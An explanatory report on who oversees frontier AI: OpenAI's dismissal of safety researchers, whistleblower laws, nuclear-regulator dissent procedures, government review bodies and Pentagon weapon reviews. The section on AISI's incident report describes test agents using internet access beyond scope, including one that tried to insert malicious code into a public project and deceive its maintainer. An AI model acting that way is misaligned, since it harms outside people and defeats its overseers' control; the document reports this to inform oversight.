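| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
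| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

Korbak added that nobody told him what he had said wrong, or when, and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason for his firing was his months of warnings about monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

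OpenAI denies firing three safety team members for raising concerns. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a "pattern of misconduct", but it did not publish the details.

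On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking to The Information and argued that its article had damaged their own work on industry-wide limits. They also pointed out that OpenAI was writing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while the inquiry was going on.

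They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety organisations. They also wanted clear rules for this contact, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations. As thezvi notes, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so clear rules would be a better test of its sincerity. The researchers had written to the bodies that oversee safety, but the public replies came from management. The Safety and Security Committee has a particular interest in the matter because it relies partly on safety staff to hear about problems.

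One fear among the researchers was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. In November, however, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, though on narrower terms than it had promised. Balesni, quoted by thezvi, said that outside auditors were already haggling over small improvements in access during the week he left. The company's reluctance therefore probably predates the dismissals.

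### What the public record cannot settle

The later reporting added detail to OpenAI's account but did not confirm it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang having access to the executive's email. That is hard to reconcile with what Wang says she was told, unless the company objected to how she used the access. Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once.

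Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. There had been a leak, and the company had good reason to look for its source. Disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, as Korbak says, but they destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. According to the researchers' letter, 394 of its employees signed a petition for slower AI development. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad to be allowed to say so.

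Signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than pressing executives to give outside investigators more access. OpenAI dismissed three people who were unusually active on the issues that were causing it trouble, and it has not named a document that any of them mishandled.

The two accounts could also both be partly true. A company can enforce a real rule against its critics while overlooking the same conduct by others. To tell whether that happened here, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules were at the time, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

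There may be legal and personal reasons not to publish everything about a dismissal, but they don't explain why OpenAI could not give the researchers its findings in writing, as Balesni publicly invited it to do. It could also have shown the evidence in confidence to someone both sides trusted.

### Why the case can deter people either way

If OpenAI punished the researchers for their safety work, their former colleagues have reason to fear the same treatment. Even if it did not, those colleagues still do not know what the researchers did wrong, so they cannot be sure of avoiding it. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial does little to reassure the colleagues. The safest course for a nervous employee is to avoid evaluators altogether.

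Korbak said the three fired researchers had heard from former colleagues who said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff, but such fear is what one would expect. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang feared staff would no longer dare to be frank with auditors.

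A modest increase in fear could make evaluators much less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose that five employees know about a dropped test, and that each has a 30% chance of telling an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up is 83%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one speaks up falls to 41%. Colleagues who have heard the same rumours may also stay silent together, which would lower that chance further.

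### From the "right to warn" to the present law

OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In spring 2024 it dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, said he gave up equity to keep his freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice that May after it became public.

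In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over safety criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

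Lawmakers have since granted part of this. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act extended the EU's existing whistleblower directive to cover reports of breaches of the act from August 2026.

| Protection | Who has it | What they can report, and to whom | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53; to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | Other staff and contractors; reports to evaluators or the press |
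| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law; to public authorities or people in the company who can act on them | Dangers that break no law |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the act; inside the company or to authorities, and to the public in limited cases | Dangers that break no rule; uncertain use to staff outside the EU |
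| Company policies | Whoever the company includes | Whatever the company allows | The company interprets and enforces its own promise |

SB 53 sets a high bar for whistleblower protection. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. To be protected, an employee who had warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring created a danger on that scale, or that OpenAI was breaking another part of the law, such as the duty to follow its published safety framework.

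The law gives covered employees some useful protections. The largest developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter. An employee who goes to court over a dismissal has to show that a protected report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A vague reference to a breach of trust would be unlikely to meet that standard.

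Korbak, Balesni and probably Wang had the kind of job that SB 53 covers, and some of their warnings to executives might count as protected reports. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt almost certainly would not count, because an outside evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The law therefore gives the least protection to staff contact with outside evaluators, which embedded evaluation depends on.

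Federal legislation could also weaken these protections. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic was circulating. The bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. Even if SB 53's whistleblower section survived such a bill, employees would have fewer breaches to report.

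Company promises can go further than the law, but they are harder to enforce. OpenAI has a published policy on raising concerns that forbids retaliation, and it maintains that the October dismissals were consistent with its principles. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic has also given its employees a clear instruction to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as the design of its models.

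### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a formal procedure for dissent among its own staff for decades. An employee who thinks that the agency has got a safety question wrong can file a "differing professional opinion". The agency's Management Directive 10.159 sets out the steps:

1. **Filing.** The employee normally tries to settle the matter informally, then submits a written statement of the position they dispute, their reasons, and what could go wrong if the agency does not change course.
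2. **Panel.** A senior manager appoints a small panel of staff who did not take part in the disputed decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, investigates, and writes a report.
3. **Written decision.** The head of the relevant office considers the report and sends the employee a decision with reasons.
4. **Appeal.** The employee can appeal, in most cases to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official.
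5. **Publication.** The agency publishes a short summary once the case is closed. The employee can ask it to release the full file, minus anything that it has to keep confidential.

Staff can also object earlier, through a separate "non-concurrence" process. An employee asked to sign off on a draft document can refuse and explain why in writing, and managers must respond in writing before they issue the document.

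Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used both. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion arguing that new information about nearby faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner could show that vital equipment would survive an earthquake. The panel disagreed with him, and the head of the reactor office rejected his opinion in May 2014. He was still an NRC employee when he lost his appeal in September. The agency then released the file, so outside engineers could read his argument and the reasons for rejecting it. But the Associated Press had already reported his objections in August, and the plant had kept running throughout.

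NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions a year, in an agency of nearly 3,000 people. They may settle most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid to file. In a 2018 study of reprisal and chilling effects, the agency's own staff found some evidence of fear. Some people who had used its dissent procedures believed they had suffered for it, for instance in their appraisals, and others kept quiet because they expected the same. The study did not establish how often managers had actually retaliated.

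Some staff have also bypassed the internal procedure. In 2016, seven Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineers, acting as private citizens, filed a petition about an electrical design flaw that affected nearly every US nuclear plant. Any member of the public can file such a petition, so their choice suggests that they did not expect the internal routes to be enough.

### What an AI company could copy

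An AI company could easily adopt written filings, a panel and a reasoned decision, but the process would have to be much faster. Peck waited about ten months for his first decision, and an AI company might release two or three major models in that time. The non-concurrence process suits a launch better. Any member of the safety staff could attach an objection to the release decision, and the person approving the launch would have to answer it in writing first.

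The panel is harder to copy because NRC staff have civil service protections, while most American companies can dismiss an employee without giving a reason. Panel members at an AI company would judge a decision by executives who control their pay and careers. An outside evaluator with suitable access could take one of the seats, and appeals could go to a board committee. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee would be the natural choice because it can stop a release.

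Companies would probably resist publishing complete objection files, sometimes with good reason, since an objection to a model's design may reveal the design. They could still publish how many objections they received, how many succeeded, how long they took to answer, and how many objectors still worked there a year later. If a company reported no objections in a year of rushed launches, outsiders should suspect that its staff did not trust the procedure.

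Under such a procedure, Balesni could have filed his objection to opaque designs in August, and outsiders would have had a dated record of what he had argued before OpenAI's leak inquiry began. The procedure would not have settled that inquiry, because a company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. OpenAI could also agree not to dismiss anyone with a recent safety objection on file until an independent lawyer had seen the evidence and confirmed that the stated reason was the real one.

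Companies need a separate rule for staff contact with evaluators. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, as Reuters reported. To make those interviews safe, a company would have to list the few subjects employees may not discuss and promise not to penalise them for anything else they say. It would also have to provide an approved way to send messages, so that employees didn't have to use Signal.

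## Are government reviewers of AI companies more credible?

Government reviewers are more credible only in some respects. A government reviewer sells no AI and cannot lose a client over a harsh report, but politicians can replace its director, stop it from publishing or shut it down. American officials did each of these things to a review body between January 2025 and June 2026.

### What a government can add

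A state can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for lying, while an outside evaluator such as METR can only negotiate. A state can also stop a product, as the US government did with Fable 5.

Governments also employ people with classified knowledge. Testing whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which of its answers are right, and most people with that knowledge work for governments. Having such staff makes reviewers more likely to recognise a danger.

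But governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. The US Commerce Department told its AI testing centre, CAISI (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), to evaluate models, but also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The centre's page on the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that the centre's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence.

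Britain and the European Union have mixed aims too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. It signed a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. The EU's AI Office both enforces AI rules and supports European AI development. These mixed aims give the politicians in charge a reason to prefer good news about some companies, though they don't prove that any particular finding was biased.

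A reviewer's record is more persuasive if it includes bad news about companies that its government favours. CAISI published research on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That work may be sound, but an American agency risks little by criticising a foreign competitor. CAISI's predecessor did better by this standard in late 2024, when it and AISI published joint results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

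### The British, American and European bodies

The table gives the position in autumn 2026.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | None of its own; part of a government department | None of its own; part of NIST | EU AI Act; part of the European Commission |
| Who can remove its head | The department | The Commerce Department | The Commission |
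| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Publication | Reports on trends, tests and its own incident | Guidance, but no recent research on models | Confidentiality rules cover much of what it receives |
| Power to act | None; it advises | None; the Commerce Department has export controls | The Commission can fine developers and restrict or withdraw models |

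AISI has much more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. AISI's weakness is that developers give it access voluntarily. They let it test models with some safeguards switched off, which very few outsiders can do, but a developer that disliked one of its reports could refuse access next time.

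CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI plan.

The centre had three heads in about three months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him while he was still being brought on board (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). MeriTalk relays a report that he was asked to resign. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the first Trump administration, resigned in July. A department spokesperson told Mitchell that the director of NIST would run the centre for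 the time being (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). In November it still had no permanent head. The public doesn't know why Burns and Fall left, so these changes don't prove interference, but they do show that the job offers little protection.

Meanwhile, the centre stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop, and that it would probably continue to test models for other agencies. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish again. In his letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. NIST does list guidance on preparing for AI incidents that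 the centre issued under its new name, but this doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that White House officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring more attention and money to the centre, which receives $10 million a year.

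The AI Office has far more legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission enforce its rules on general-purpose models, mostly through the Office. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model and ask for the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

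A scientific panel of outside experts advises the Office. Panel members must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the Office a "qualified alert", and they can ask the Commission to demand information they need. The panel's weak point is that the Commission selects its members for renewable terms and decides what to do about their alerts. The act itself does not require the Commission to publish an alert, so the Commission could ignore one without the public finding out.

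The Commission is also a political body, and it negotiates trade with a US government that has complained about European technology rules. An investigation of an American developer could become part of a wider dispute. By early November the Office had held its enforcement powers for only about three months, not long enough to show whether it would use them against a large developer when that was politically awkward.

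### The White House's unpublished review scheme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to design a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

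Thirty days would be long by current standards, since some outside evaluators have had less than a week. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. But the definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could also miss dangerous models if important developers don't participate, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

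The White House finished the detailed rules in August. It decided to share them only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but nobody could scan or photograph the final version at the meeting where officials presented it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the rules were still unpublished.

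Governments normally consult companies about rules that will affect them, but American regulators usually publish a draft and let anyone comment on it. Here the companies under review helped write rules that other people cannot read, and even those companies have to work partly from memory. Forlini (2026) notes that only a select group of companies would know the details. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the meetings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

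The government has a good reason to keep the test itself classified. Developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the NSA was most worried about. That reason does not apply to rules about who conducts a review, how long it lasts, or what happens when a model does badly. Axios also reports that the final version had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they have not yet released. The Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally, had just shown why such reports would be useful.

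Secrecy makes the government's silence about a model almost impossible to interpret, because the model may have passed the review, failed it or never entered it. If officials published a list of the models they had reviewed and normally announced the results, the public would notice a missing result.

Political interference would make even an announced clearance much less informative to outsiders. In the earlier probability model, a clearance from reviewers with all three links at 0.9 lowered the estimated risk from 20% to 6.3%. If a political office suppressed half of the unwelcome reports and announced a clearance instead, the estimate after a clearance would be 13.7%, even with equally skilled reviewers.

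The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks, because the government put export controls on Fable 5 only ten days after the president signed the order. A developer deciding whether to volunteer has to consider that the government can restrict its product under a different law without publishing its evidence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions fit with the voluntary policy.

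### AISI's report on 122 test runs

In August 2026 AISI published findings that were awkward for two companies and for itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. Staff found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet during a cybersecurity test.

The test compared a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access and tested the models without the misuse filters that developers include in the public versions, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not try to break out of the isolated test environment, but some used their internet access in ways that AISI had not anticipated.

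| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI gave the totals and the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The count of 9 runs for Mythos 5 and the row for the other models come from subtraction.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called the incident its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent against a real person without specific instructions.

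Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from a single line of activity, and one agent left behind accounts and material that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The other five models had no incidents, but this is also limited evidence because they averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has a 39% chance of getting through nine without an incident.

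AISI was open about its own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, which may have encouraged it to break them, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet connection in this way. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it admitted that it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It also published a longer technical paper within eight days of the discovery (Willison, 2026, quoted it on 5 August), whereas the public summary of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI took ten weeks.

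AISI's online summary does not name the software project, the people the agents targeted or the other five models. Leaving out the people and the project protects them from further trouble. The reason for leaving out the models is less clear, since naming them would have let readers see whose models had stayed within bounds. AISI's agreements with developers may have prevented it from naming the models.

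Readers could give AISI too much credit for publishing. It had to warn GitHub, which hosted the project, and other people the agents had contacted, so the story might well have become public anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just disclosed similar incidents, which made this one less embarrassing for them. AISI said it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, but its general security monitoring caught the behaviour, rather than the test.

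Even so, within days AISI named two models from developers whose goodwill it depends on and described its own errors. This is good evidence that AISI will report bad news that others could also discover, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a damaging result known only to itself and the developer. AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently, but the two were still working out what the review would cover.

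### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had a longer record before the US government dismissed its members. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in 2022 to investigate major cybersecurity failures. Its members included senior officials from bodies such as the NSA and the FBI, as well as security experts from private companies. The board could not subpoena anyone, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

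Its best-known report, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, came out in April 2024. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and get into the email accounts of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, at 22 organisations. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate account of the theft on its website. Microsoft had said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked through a crash report, and it corrected this only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

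Several things probably made this candour possible. Microsoft did not choose or pay the board's members, and it could not stop DHS from publishing. The private members had reputations to protect and enough expertise to challenge the company's explanations. Having so many industry members created a risk of conflicts of interest, but for this review Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, served as acting deputy chair in place of Heather Adkins, an executive at Microsoft's competitor Google. The government had also been a victim, so it had its own reasons to want a full explanation.

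The lack of subpoena power mattered less because Microsoft cooperated. The US government is a very large Microsoft customer, and a refusal would have looked very bad in the report. A company with fewer government contracts might have refused. Even with Microsoft's cooperation, neither the company nor the board could establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

The board's record on the government was much weaker. In 2021, Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into the networks of several federal agencies. It never conducted that review, ProPublica reported in 2024. Officials had it examine a flaw in a widely used piece of software instead. A SolarWinds report would have had to cover the failures of federal agencies, some of which had seats on the board. The board's harsh treatment of Microsoft is therefore weak evidence of how it would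 have treated its members' employers.

The CSRB lost all its members on 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to China that had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. Brookings says the decision derailed that investigation.

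The dismissals covered every committee, so they don't show that anyone was punishing the board for its findings, but they do show how easily its members could be removed. The board existed because a president had ordered it and a department had set it up. Its members had no protected terms, and nobody had a legal duty to let them finish an inquiry. DHS had asked Congress in 2023 to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress had not done so. Publishing its findings and including outside experts had helped the board criticise a powerful company, but neither protected its members from dismissal.

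The department told the dismissed members that they were welcome to reapply. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), by a critic who had served on one of the department's committees, predicts that the new committees will tell officials what they want to hear. Former members who must ask the same officials to reappoint them do have a reason to be careful.

### Should the law make government reviewers independent?

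A statute could give reviewers fixed terms and a guaranteed budget, allow their dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, empower them to demand evidence, and require them to publish. With these protections, the Cyber Safety Review Board could probably have finished its work on Salt Typhoon, and White House officials would have had to break or change the law to stop CAISI from publishing. Publishing the conditions reviewers work under would also help outsiders, who now have to guess what pressure the reviewers face. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that decisions of such public consequence should be explained in public, and that this "is not happening."

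A statute may not stop a determined president from dismissing reviewers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which monitors US counterterrorism programmes, is an independent agency. In early 2025 Trump dismissed its Democratic members, which left it with too few members to issue reports as a board. In April 2026 he dismissed the members of the National Science Board (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation*), although a statute requires that board to exist (AIP, 2026, *The Week of April 27, 2026*). The US constitution may limit Congress's power to prevent such dismissals. In Seila Law v. CFPB (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a rule protecting the single director of a financial regulator from dismissal at will.

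These cases weaken the argument for a statute but don't defeat it. According to Brookings, the privacy board's staff or its one remaining member could still publish a report on a project the board had begun earlier. If a president empties a body that the law requires, the vacancies are visible, and Congress or the courts can press for replacements. Protection from dismissal also works better in some countries than in others, so the American experience doesn't settle the question for Britain or the EU.

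Another objection is that independent reviewers may have less influence and see fewer secrets. An office close to the president can get a minister's attention quickly, and intelligence agencies may share more with people they see as on the same team. Independent reviewers are at a real disadvantage here when a danger is urgent. But a reviewer whose findings stay inside the White House has influence over the government without credibility with the public.

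Some people object to independent boards on democratic grounds, because voters could not remove the members of a board that wrongly blocked a useful medical model for a year. This is a good argument against giving the board the final decision, but not against protecting its findings. Reviewers could publish their conclusions so that ministers could not hide advice they rejected. An elected minister would still decide whether to block the model, and would explain any disagreement with the reviewers.

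Companies may also tell a reviewer less once it can compel answers, because their lawyers will check every sentence. AISI's unusual access depends partly on trust. The EU has tried to keep some informality by letting the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making a formal demand. The possibility of a demand gives the developer more reason to cooperate during the dialogue.

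Hatheway would rely less on any single state body. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. Politicians would find it harder to silence several institutes than to dismiss one board. But the institutes would still need access to models, and unless a law guaranteed it, developers could continue to choose which institutes to admit.

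A duty to publish would probably be the most useful protection to start with, because it can be introduced without settling who can dismiss whom. Parliament or Congress could require AISI or CAISI to name each model it reviews, publish a summary within a fixed time, and attach a redaction statement that covers cuts by ministers as well as developers. Reviewers could still keep the details of an attack secret, but an official who suppressed a finding would have to disclose having done so.

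## Who reviews military AI, and can they say no?

Pentagon staff do most safety reviews of American military AI, and a few of them can say no. But senior officials can waive or rewrite some of the rules, and the public rarely finds out what the reviewers concluded.

### Four reviews of an autonomous weapon

Under Pentagon policy, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A new American drone that searches an area for enemy tanks and attacks them on its own would be an example.

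Engineers start with developmental testing, which checks whether the drone meets its technical specifications, such as recognising a tank from two kilometres away. Operational testing follows, perhaps with smoke, decoys and jamming. Lawyers carry out a legal review, and senior officials have to approve the project twice under a policy called Directive 3000.09, before formal development and again before fielding.

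| Review | Who conducts it | Who can waive or shorten it | Who sees the result | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental testing | Programme office, contractors and service test centres | Officials in charge of the programme can adapt the test plan | Programme and Pentagon officials | Still required |
| Operational testing | Service test agencies; the Pentagon's test office oversees listed programmes | The Pentagon can put a weapon into use before testing ends | Pentagon and Congress; the public has lost access to the annual reports | Still law for major programmes, with a much smaller test office |
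| Legal review | Military and civilian lawyers | Nobody, under Directive 3000.09 | Officials involved | Still required, with a ten-day target for counter-drone weapons |
| Senior review | Three senior officials at each stage | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, for urgent military need | Officials involved | 2023 rules apparently in force; a rewrite is overdue |

Developmental testing is the least independent of the four, because the managers who run it work closely with the drone's manufacturer and want the drone to succeed. They have a good reason to look for faults early, when repairs are cheap, but their incentive to report faults weakens as the production decision approaches.

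### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the 2023 text in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Before development starts, the project needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. All three officials have to agree at each stage, so any one of them can block the weapon.

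They check, among other things, that the drone will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. They also check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack.

Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The second exemption is understandable, since a crew may have only seconds to react, but it covers some of the autonomous weapons with the longest history of use.

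There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through it, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon. Even a record of no refusals would be hard to interpret, because the services might avoid proposing weapons they expected to fail, or design them to fit an exemption.

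Waivers are also hard for outsiders to see. Lawmakers have drafted a section of the US Code that would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of them (AGORA, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). This would at least make it harder to use the exception for urgent military need to routinely bypass the review.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it.

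It is hard to predict whether the update will weaken the review. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can relax it without a vote in Congress. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If these became law, a secretary would find them much harder to relax.

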